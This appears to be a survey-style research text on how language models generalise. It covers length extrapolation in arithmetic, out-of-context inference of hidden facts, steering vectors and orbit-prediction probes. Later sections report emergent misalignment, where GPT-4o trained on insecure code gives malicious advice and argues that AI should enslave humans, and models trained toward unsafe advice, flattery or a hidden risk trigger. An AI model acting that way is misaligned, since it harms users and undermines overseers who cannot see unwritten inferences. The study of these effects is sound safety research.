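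Somewhat larger models and training sets of up to 50,000 sums produced the same rule. Xu and colleagues suggest that their findings might extend to large language models. That is possible, but commercial models train on numbers of many lengths, so their training data is unlikely to have a digit place that is always zero.

Transformers sometimes take account of inputs that never varied in training. Zhou and colleagues trained one to report whether 20 bits were all ones, using data in which the last five bits were always one. It was still right every time when one of those five bits was zero. A single attention operation can search the whole input for a zero, and skipping the last five positions would make the search more complicated. This suggests that a transformer learns the rule that fits its training data and is simplest to express in its own operations.

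### The RASP-L conjecture

To make that idea testable, Zhou and colleagues used RASP, a programming language designed to match what transformers can compute. Some of its operations act on each token separately, while others gather information from earlier tokens as attention does. RASP has no loops or branches. Their restricted version, RASP-L, also limits arithmetic on position numbers to comparing two positions or moving to a neighbouring one, so a program cannot, for example, halve a position to find the middle of the prompt.

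The RASP-Generalization Conjecture concerns transformers trained to near-perfect performance on their training distribution. It predicts that such a model is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. Realisability: a single transformer, with one setting of its weights, can compute the correct next token for inputs of every length.
2. Simplicity: a RASP-L program can express this computation.
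3. Diversity: the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but goes wrong on other inputs.

According to the conjecture, counting should extrapolate to longer sequences. The prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model has to write 2 3 4 5. A short program can do this by reading the latest number, stopping if it equals the second number in the prompt, and otherwise adding one. These steps do not depend on the length of the sequence. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost always right on sequences of 100. Models did not generalise when all their training sequences had the same length, as expected from the third condition.

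Whether models can copy sequences longer than those in training depends on how much the tokens repeat. If every token is different, an induction head is enough, and it can be written as a short RASP-L program. Models trained on sequences of up to 40 different tokens copied sequences of 50 perfectly. If the sequence has only two kinds of token, as in "a b a a b", the latest token matches many places, and the model has to keep track of its exact position. The conjecture predicts that models will fail on longer sequences of this kind, and they did. On ordinary addition, they did no better than chance once the test examples were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

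The conjecture does not predict how far a model will generalise, and failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. RASP-L is also poorly suited to numerical methods such as the regression algorithms discussed earlier, which transformers can at least approximate. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that a large network with random starting weights may not learn a short program even if one exists, because it mixes many computations together.

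### Digit order, labels and written steps

The conjecture also suggests how to change a task so that models can extend it. Writing the answer with the units digit first means that each carry depends only on the place just completed. Labels can solve the problem of finding the right digits. With labels, Zhou and colleagues wrote 54 + 37 as

a5 b4 + a3 b7

and the reversed answer, 91, as b1 a9. The model can then find the two tens digits by looking for the label "a" and does not have to count positions.

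With both changes, most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums in which every place produced a carry. With labels but the usual digit order, models could solve random sums longer than those in training but failed on these long carry chains. Long chains are rare in random sums, so a model that uses only the few digits to the right of each place gets nearly all of them correct. Models trained on carry chains of all lengths generalised with the usual order too.

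Written intermediate steps, often called a scratchpad or chain of thought, can turn a long computation into many short predictions. To decide whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s, for instance, a model can write "even" or "odd" after each 1 it reaches. With this scratchpad and labels, all models trained on strings of up to 40 bits were perfectly accurate on strings of 50 bits. But when the task was to find the most frequent symbol, a scratchpad made models less accurate. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the steps they chose, which were harder to express in RASP-L than the task itself.

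Another approach is to change the network. *Looped* transformers apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs, which gives them the loop that RASP-L lacks. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that, on tasks such as addition and copying, looped transformers generalised better than the ordinary transformers it tested.

### Position encodings and training time

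Most transformers get information about token order from a position encoding. If a network learns a separate code for each position, the codes for positions beyond the longest training input remain untrained. Zhou and colleagues trained every code by shifting their training examples around the model's input window. Shifting the examples does not help with distances between tokens that are longer than any in training.

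Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the two problems by keeping the total input at 256 tokens. Their models had to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, and the tests used other delays. They compared three designs:

- RoPE, the standard method in large language models, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position.
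- ALiBi lowers the attention scores of distant tokens.
- The third design had no explicit encoding. Such a network can still infer order, because each position has access only to the positions before it.

All three designs were accurate on the delays used in training. On other delays, the design without a position encoding did best and RoPE did worst, in line with earlier studies of longer inputs. Training on a wider range of delays extended the range over which copying worked, but less than proportionally. The models had eight layers and were trained only to copy, so the ranking may not hold for a language model that needs word order for many other purposes.

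Longer training can worsen performance on contexts longer than those seen in training. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), this performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked later and higher, at 44,000 steps, but still declined. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, greatly reduced the problem. The proposed explanation is that models overfit to the training length. The decline resembles what happened in the regression and modular arithmetic models that found a general solution and later lost it.

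### From the conjecture to theorems

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a fully defined language whose programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition and compare the counts. The paper's theorem concerns an idealised learner that considers the transformers that fit all inputs up to length n/2 and chooses one that is nearly the simplest. If a C-RASP program that uses positions only in limited ways can express the task, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n.

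They also proved that adding n-digit numbers and copying arbitrary strings fall outside the class of functions this guarantee covers. Suppose one person holds the first half of an input and another holds the second half. For any function in the class, the first person can tell the second everything needed to compute it in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For two 1,000-digit numbers, this would be a fixed multiple of about 11 bits. But the second person cannot add the numbers without knowing the first number, which contains over 3,300 bits of information. That amount grows in proportion to the number of digits, so the message is too short once the numbers are long enough.

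In experiments, the theory predicted success and failure well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The models generalised on the 13 of 17 simple formal languages that had a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division for models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on up to 500.

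The 2024 theorem guarantees success beyond some training length but does not give that length. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) derived the first estimates of it, for small transformers. It proved that a model generalises when its behaviour on short inputs can simulate its behaviour on long ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and compute a training length that is always sufficient, even for programs equivalent to two-layer transformers. Such an algorithm could also decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

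The situation is better for transformers with fixed numerical precision, which is how real computers run them. For these, a length that grows exponentially with the size of the program is sufficient, and in the worst case a learner needs strings that long. Individual tasks may need only much shorter strings.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) finds that increasing the length of training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more examples. Experiments from 2021 that Yang and colleagues cite are consistent with this. Models with up to three billion parameters failed on 20-digit sums after training on 15-digit sums, but training on 30-digit sums allowed generalisation to 60 digits.

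### Models that label their own longer problems

A model that can go only slightly beyond its training length can reach much greater lengths if it is trained in stages. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a 14-million-parameter transformer with no position encoding. The researchers first trained the model on correctly labelled short problems. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 slightly longer problems, and the researchers trained it further on those answers together with the older data.

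| Task | Longest labelled problems | Length reached | Accuracy at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units digit first | 16 digits | 100 digits | nearly 100% |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | 70 digits | above 98% |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | 100% |
| Copying a string of digits | 10 digits | 120 digits | 100% |

Reversed addition and copying needed no checks on the model's answers, but addition in the usual order collapsed after a few rounds without them. The researchers noticed that wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. For multiplication, they also trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the accuracy of the labels from 31% to 93.3%, though neither check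 used the correct answers.

The models memorised the wrong labels that got through and became less likely to correct those mistakes in later rounds. A small share of wrong labels did little harm to performance on other problems, but beyond a certain share, each round produced worse labels for the next until performance collapsed. Models could tolerate more wrong labels after 20 rounds than after five.

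The model therefore progressed gradually from 16 digits to 100. By the end, it had trained on sums almost as long as those in the test, using labels it had produced itself. For the method to work, someone must supply longer problems in a suitable order, and the model must already be right fairly often at the next length, which it was not for multiplication without written steps. Lee and colleagues also note that difficulty is much harder to measure in areas such as natural language than in addition. The method does not require starting from scratch, since pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters improved faster than the small transformer.

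### Written steps and calculators in large models

Writing out its working does not guarantee that a large language model will succeed on longer problems. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied models with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings. They proved that such models can in principle carry out any computation with written steps, but are guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs only on problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Addition is in this class, so the limit matters more for harder problems, such as tracking objects through a long series of swaps.

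The guarantee extends to any computation if the vocabulary can grow with the problem and the steps have the right format. Each stored item gets a unique label, much like the labels for digits, and the model records every change of value. Suppose the record for x, which starts at 0, is

0→1, 1→0, 0→1

Searching a record for the latest entry generalises poorly to longer records. A model can instead work out the current value of x by counting changes to and from a value. If the record shows two changes to 1 and one change away from it, x must now be 1. Kraus and colleagues found that labels and records of this kind helped both small transformers trained from scratch and pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters.

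In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on sums of one to 100 digits and asked them to write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that did not run code. In most errors, the model had either shifted one number relative to the other or mishandled a carry where the digits added up to 9 or 10. Together, these two kinds of error made up 87.9% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They correspond to the two difficulties in the small experiments, finding matching digits and passing on carries.

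GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold up to three digits, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. Outsiders do not know which lengths these models were trained on, so the results are clearer evidence of unreliable addition than of a failure to extrapolate.

Language models do arithmetic much more accurately when they reason before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right with minimal reasoning and 98.4% with maximal reasoning, while its accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.2% to 97.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less, from 82.2% to 91.0% on addition and from 20.6% to 42.2% on multiplication. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are a guide to the effect of reasoning, not to current accuracy.

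When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro execute code, it usually computed the sum with a short Python script and made far fewer errors. The remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying its answer incorrectly. Long numbers repeat the same ten digits many times, and small transformers had trouble copying such repetitive strings when they were longer than those seen in training.

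A model can also use a tool for each small step. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied Mamba, an architecture whose memory, unlike a transformer's, does not grow with the input. They proved that if such a model can call a tool only once, it must eventually fail as a task's answers get longer, because its memory cannot distinguish all the possible answers. Repeated calls to an external memory remove this limit. After training on worked examples that used pointers to read from such a memory and add numbers of up to five digits, Mamba could add numbers of 1,000 digits.

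## Recovering a hidden function from scattered training documents

A language model can learn a function from solved examples in the same prompt as the question. Fine-tuning can instead spread the examples over thousands of documents, and a later prompt can ask about the function without including any examples. To answer without writing out any reasoning, the model must have combined the documents during training. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because no single document states the hidden fact, and out of context because the evidence is absent from the prompt.

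A safety concern motivated this research. A developer might delete a dangerous fact, such as how to make a biological pathogen, from a training set but leave hints about it in other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. A model might then infer the fact from those hints. The inference would leave no written trace, so people monitoring the model's output could easily miss it.

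Let z be the hidden fact. The training documents come from a distribution φ_T(z) and the test questions from another, φ_E(z). Both depend on z, but the questions are out of distribution because they have a different form from the training documents. For example, a model trained only on distances and directions from a city may be asked to name a dish eaten there.

### Five hidden facts

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on five tasks and GPT-4 on four of them, leaving out Functions because of the cost.

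| Task | What a training document gives | Example of what the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction between a numbered city and a known one | City 50337 is Paris |
| Coins | The result of one flip of a named coin | The coin lands heads 70% of the time |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The function is x + 14 |
| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, always one of the same two | The two functions are x − 1 and 3x |
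| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of several hidden bits is odd or even | The first bit is 1 |

In the Locations task, one document might put City 50337 at 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. The city could then be anywhere on a circle around Santiago. A distance of 16,900 kilometres from Sydney gives a second circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and further documents can settle which point is right. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres, so the model had to combine many documents. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, which prevented the model from just picking a close neighbour.

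The Functions documents were short Python programs. Each of 19 functions had a random six-letter name, and the inputs ranged from −99 to 98. As with the functions in the first section, many rules fit any one example. If a program prints −19 for the input −75, the function might be x + 56, or x divided by 4 and rounded down.

A model could also get some answers right without learning anything, because Paris is a common answer to questions about cities. The baseline for most open questions was therefore how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different name. With 19 functions, a model that ignored the name and always gave one of the 19 definitions would be right about 5% of the time. For multiple-choice questions about locations, the baseline was the original model's accuracy.

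### What the models could state

The researchers fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models on the Locations task, each with 25,225 documents about five cities identified by codes. The models predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres, and correctly named the city a code stood for 56% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about local food, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%, even though the four alternatives came from nearby countries. Answering these questions required two unwritten steps, from the code to the country and from the country to the dish.

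The researchers chose the five cities because they were large and famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The 56% result therefore applies to cities that were already likely answers after pretraining. The models also predicted distances below 2,000 kilometres less accurately, because the training data contained no distances that short to known cities.

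On Functions, the models could write correct Python definitions of most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but had more difficulty with functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. They could also invert functions. For example, given the output −76 of a hidden function x − 1, the model has to give the input −75. Earlier research had found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this problem doesn't arise with functions because the model already learned to invert ordinary arithmetic during pretraining.

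The evidence that models can compose hidden functions is much weaker. About half of the training documents composed functions or added and subtracted their outputs, using eight of the 19 functions, including x + 14 and 3x + 2. Success at composing those eight is not evidence that the model worked out how to combine them by itself. On functions that the training documents never combined, the models beat the baseline by only 6% on composition and by 20% on adding or subtracting outputs. This fits the earlier finding that models that have learned separate operations often cannot combine them.

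The models' accuracy could also differ widely between similar functions. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they had apparently learned that the function added a small number, but not which one. The researchers do not know why the results for the two functions differed so much.

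The Coins task required the model to combine evidence from many documents. Even an ideal statistician needs about 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. In that many flips, the two coins give about 85 and 98 heads on average, and each count typically varies by four or five. When the researchers asked which of the two rates was right, every model was more likely to answer 80%, but this tendency was stronger in models trained on 80% coins. From its strength, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models therefore contained information about the rate that their answers alone did not reveal.

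In Mixture of Functions, no name indicated that there was anything to identify. The GPT-3.5 models predicted the training data almost perfectly but did poorly at picking the two functions from a list of five, though still better than the baseline. On Parity Learning, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of a bit. Two Llama 3 models also beat the baseline on this task, so the effect is not specific to OpenAI's models.

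### Documents in the prompt and larger models

The researchers also tested a GPT-3.5 model without fine-tuning by placing up to 200 training documents in its prompt, and did not allow it to reason in writing. Its average results were worse than those of the fine-tuned models on all five tasks. It essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, but beat the baseline on the two tasks with functions. The comparison favours fine-tuning because it used far more documents, about 5,000 relevant ones per question in Functions and up to 32,000 in Parity Learning. But adding more documents to the prompt might not have helped much, because going from 10 to 200 brought little or no improvement.

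This comparison suggests that the fine-tuned models had already inferred the hidden facts during training. If they had only memorised the documents and worked out the facts when questioned, the original model should have been able to do the same with the documents in its prompt, but it failed.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. On the Locations task, it also predicted distances more accurately. On the other three, it was no better at predicting new examples of the training data but still answered more questions about the hidden facts correctly. This suggests that the ability to infer hidden facts improves with scale, although the two models may differ in more than size.

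Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to show this ability in cases that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. Both models they tested are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from that judgement. The datasets were also artificial, each designed to teach a few particular facts. In ordinary pretraining data, hints are scattered among many irrelevant documents, which could make inference harder, but the data are also more varied, which could make it easier.

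### A new rule or a new name for an old one

Critics have objected that fine-tuning may have taught the models very little. GPT-3.5 could apply x + 14, invert it and write it in Python before fine-tuning, if a user mentioned it. The random six-letter name was not yet linked to any function. On the critics' account, each training example slightly strengthens the link between the name and whatever internal representation improves the prediction. After thousands of examples, the name activates the representation of x + 14 much as the written formula would. The ability to state the rule would then come entirely from pretraining, and fine-tuning would add only the link.

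The researchers did test functions that are probably rare in pretraining data, and the models could define and invert functions that add constants as large as 883. This does not answer the objection, because a model can work with x + 883 as soon as a user writes it in a prompt. It must therefore have some way to represent that function, whether or not the function appeared in the pretraining data.

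The researchers replied that their models predicted the training data much more reliably than they stated the rule. If a name simply activated a complete concept, the two abilities should have appeared together. Yet the models learned to predict a mixture of functions almost perfectly without being able to identify the functions reliably. One of the researchers later found a correlation of only about 0.16, across models and functions, between accuracy on inputs outside the training range and success at writing the definition.

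The reply shows that a model can learn to predict a function without being able to describe it, so the simplest version of the objection is wrong. But the reply does not show that fine-tuning created a new concept. A weak link to an existing representation might activate it enough for the model to produce the right numbers but not the right definition.

An experiment could test whether fine-tuning builds new concepts or only links names to concepts the model already has. Researchers would first put definitions of many functions in prompts and record which ones the original model can apply and invert. They would then fine-tune it on input–output pairs from both the functions it could use and those it could not, including some invented operations that it could not apply. All the functions would have to be expressible in ordinary words or code, and the model would have to learn to predict both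 groups equally well. If it could later state only the functions it had been able to use before, fine-tuning probably just linked names to existing concepts. If it could also state the others, fine-tuning must have built something new. Training a model from scratch would give firmer control, since the researchers could exclude a concept from the pretraining data.

### A single added direction

Later research supports the objection by showing how little fine-tuning has to change in a model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the Locations and Functions tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They also trained the model to choose either the risky or the safe option in many invented scenarios, without labelling the options as risky or safe. They then tested whether the model could describe itself as risk-taking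 or cautious.

They fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices whose output is added to the model's own. To find out what these matrices did, they recorded the vectors that a single trained layer added at 20 positions in a training example and at 20 positions in an unrelated text about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line. The fine-tuned layer was therefore doing something close to

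h → h + v

where h is the model's activation and v is a fixed vector, known as a steering vector.

Wang and colleagues then trained a vector v directly, without LoRA. For Locations and Functions, they added it only at the tokens of the coded name. These models matched or beat the LoRA models on questions about the hidden fact. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) used the same single-vector approach to recover behaviour that fine-tuning had taught.

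If adding a fixed vector is enough for the model to apply 3x + 2 and write its definition, the rest of the model must already have been able to do both, because the vector cannot itself contain the procedure. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns a representation of the concept during pretraining, that many parts of the model use it, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that activates it. For the model trained to be cautious, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering", but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The vectors for Locations and Functions could not be interpreted this way.

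The researchers call their hypothesis fuzzy, and some of their results do not fit a simple version of it. They could turn "City 12345" into London in early layers by subtracting the model's activations for the code from its activations for "London" and adding the difference. But the vectors found by training pointed in very different directions from this one, and they varied between training runs. Many directions can apparently produce the same behaviour, so the model does not seem to have a single direction for each concept that training must find.

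When the researchers trained LoRA on all layers instead of one, the model almost never correctly answered questions about hidden locations and functions. They think training a single layer works better because it overfits less. A model's failure to state a hidden rule may therefore come from the training method rather than the data.

The vector explanation remains untested for more complicated hidden facts. In a fourth task, the model had to behave riskily only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then report that it had such a trigger. A fixed vector was enough to produce the conditional behaviour, but neither the vector nor LoRA produced a model that could report having a trigger.

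If fine-tuning relies on existing representations, its success should depend on the state of the pretrained model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of the open model OLMo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. Success on Functions and Locations rose and fell sharply between versions, while the pretraining loss and ordinary benchmark scores looked stable. They conjecture that the representations needed for these tasks can break and recover during pretraining.

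Similar swings appeared in tests without fine-tuning. In one, the prompt contained solved sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The largest model got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A result from a single version of a model may therefore not hold for versions trained for slightly more or less time.

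### The same mechanism produces false inferences

In the tasks above, the documents together pointed to a right answer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied cases where a pattern in the data suggests a conclusion that does not follow. They fine-tuned five language models on facts about fictitious people. The data gave both a city and a language for a fifth of the people, for example that someone lives in Paris and speaks French, and only a city for the rest. The researchers then tested whether the models would infer the missing languages.

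The models learned the real pairings of cities and languages almost perfectly. But they also learned most of the invented pairings, such as a link between where people live and which programming language they use. The researchers measured this by counting how many possible answers the model gave a higher probability than the one that fitted the pattern. The average count was between 0 and 0.13 for real pairings and usually below 2 for invented ones, so the models learned the invented pairings less firmly. As few as four people per pairing were enough for the models to learn it.

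Huang and colleagues trace this to a preference of gradient descent for weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A small example gives the idea. Let the columns stand for Alice and Raul, and the rows for living in Paris and speaking French. The data say that both live in Paris and that Alice speaks French, but leave out Raul's language:

[1 1; 1 x]

The nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, when x = 0, and 2, the smallest possible value, when x = 1. A learner that minimises the nuclear norm therefore predicts that Raul speaks French. The calculation would be the same if the second row stood for programming in Java, because it uses no information about whether one fact causes the other.

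The actual analysis concerns a one-layer transformer and is more complicated, but it makes a testable prediction about architecture. The transformer made such inferences when its output and value matrices were separate, but not when the researchers merged them into one. The merged version can compute everything the separate version can, so the difference comes from inductive bias.

If developers remove a fact from the training data for safety reasons, a model may still reconstruct it from the remaining documents. But if those documents happen to share a misleading pattern, the model may state something false with the same confidence.

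### Broad changes from narrow data

The hidden cause of a set of documents can also be the character of someone who might have written them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and argued that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The code was nearly the same, so the difference must have come from the implied intention. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites related results as a sign that language models can infer general properties of the process that produced their fine-tuning data.

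As in the experiments with city codes, fine-tuning appears to produce this effect by activating a representation that the model already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations common to four unrelated kinds of training data. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

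Training on harmless-looking data about one subject can also shift a model's views on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic language and never mentioned parties or politicians. The researchers scored both copies' views on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On average, the copy trained on right-leaning answers scored 0.186 further right than the original model, and the copy trained on left-leaning answers scored 0.168 further left.

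Practical datasets had similar effects. Training on 62 business and finance questions with a right- or left-leaning slant produced about three quarters of the shift. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity consultant, produced 90% of the left-leaning shift. Training also changed how the models answered questions about physical directions. The original model chose options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time, compared with 54% for the model trained on right-leaning economics and 42% for the model trained on left-leaning economics. Choices between east and west stayed at 50%, so this effect may come from word associations rather than a political identity.

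Graham and colleagues also put five training examples in the prompt of the original model. On economics, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects it moved the model in the same direction but usually much less, so prompting can be a quick but incomplete way to predict what fine-tuning will do. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the left-leaning shift and reduced the right-leaning one even more, leaving a significant change on only two of the ten subjects.

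These experiments differ from the Locations task because their training data do not determine the answer. Thousands of distances leave only one place where City 50337 can be, but 200 answers about economics do not determine what their author thinks about criminal justice. The models filled in the rest from associations in their pretraining data, much as Huang and colleagues' models filled in a missing fact. This is strong evidence that the effects of fine-tuning can spread far beyond its subject, but not that the model has found a true hidden cause.

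How far a trait spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They did the same with excessive flattery. The two rates fell close to a straight line after a standard transformation:

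Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical advice were 84%, its rate of unsafe repair advice would be 54%.

For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models, despite differences in size and architecture. The line was less accurate for a model left out of the fit, explaining a median of 67% of the variation in that model's rates for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned about the trained subject.

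Training only some of the layers changed the slope of the line. When the researchers trained only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. A model could therefore learn the narrow behaviour well with less effect on other subjects. This did not work for flattery, which appeared on new subjects at almost the same rate as on the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained.

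## Predicting planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, but researchers can also use it to find out what pretraining has already taught the model. Vafa and colleagues did this in 2025 with a transformer trained on planetary orbits. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described these orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. His description predicted where planets would be, but it did not explain why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

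F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The law also covers tides and falling objects. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses or something like Newton's force law, and its predictions alone would not show which.

### Accurate positions and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, leaving out the weak forces between planets. They recorded the coordinates of every body at regular intervals of a week or six months, and turned them into tokens by dividing each axis into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about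 a thousandth of the error from assuming that planets stay where they are.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the correct force for 1% of the observations. The model predicted the rest poorly. A much simpler method did well when it was given the true positions, velocities and masses and used the forces from the two most similar labelled observations. The labelled observations were therefore enough for a method that had the right variables.

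In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the model predicted only the strength of the force. The researchers applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. With the simpler method's predictions, the search found Newton's law every time. With the transformer's predictions, it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including these two:

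F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model could not have inferred the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search again found a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

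They concluded that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are good evidence that the model did not use Newton's law to extrapolate, but weaker evidence that it used several other laws. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so it could also have produced five strange formulas from poor predictions that followed no law.

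### The inductive bias probe

A model might fail on force but still use the right variables for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A model fine-tuned on a small dataset has to fill in the cases that the dataset leaves out, and the way it does so reveals which inputs it treats as alike. The probe has five steps:

1. Choose a world model to test for. This is a rule φ that assigns every input x a state φ(x).
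2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Collect every copy's predictions for the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs in the same state get the same predictions and inputs in different states get different ones.

Suppose a counter starts at the first of five positions on a line and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay (S). The sequences "R R L" and "R S" both end at position 2. A model that tracks the position should give both sequences the same output, whether that output is 0 or 1. If the small dataset has no example that ends at position 2, neither output is wrong, so the probe measures consistency and not accuracy.

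When there are finitely many states and two possible outputs, the probe has two measures. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for x by the copy fine-tuned on dataset D:

R-IB = probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when x and x′ have the same state
D-IB = 1 − probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when x and x′ have different states

R-IB measures whether the model makes the same predictions for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs in different states. Both are necessary because a model that gives every input the same output has perfect R-IB. The scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 means that the predictions contain no information about the state.

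The state of an orbit is continuous and consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Two orbits can be in nearly the same state, so the probe needs a graded measure, which Vafa and colleagues call extrapolative predictability. In the orbit experiment, it was

I(x, x′) = −average over D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

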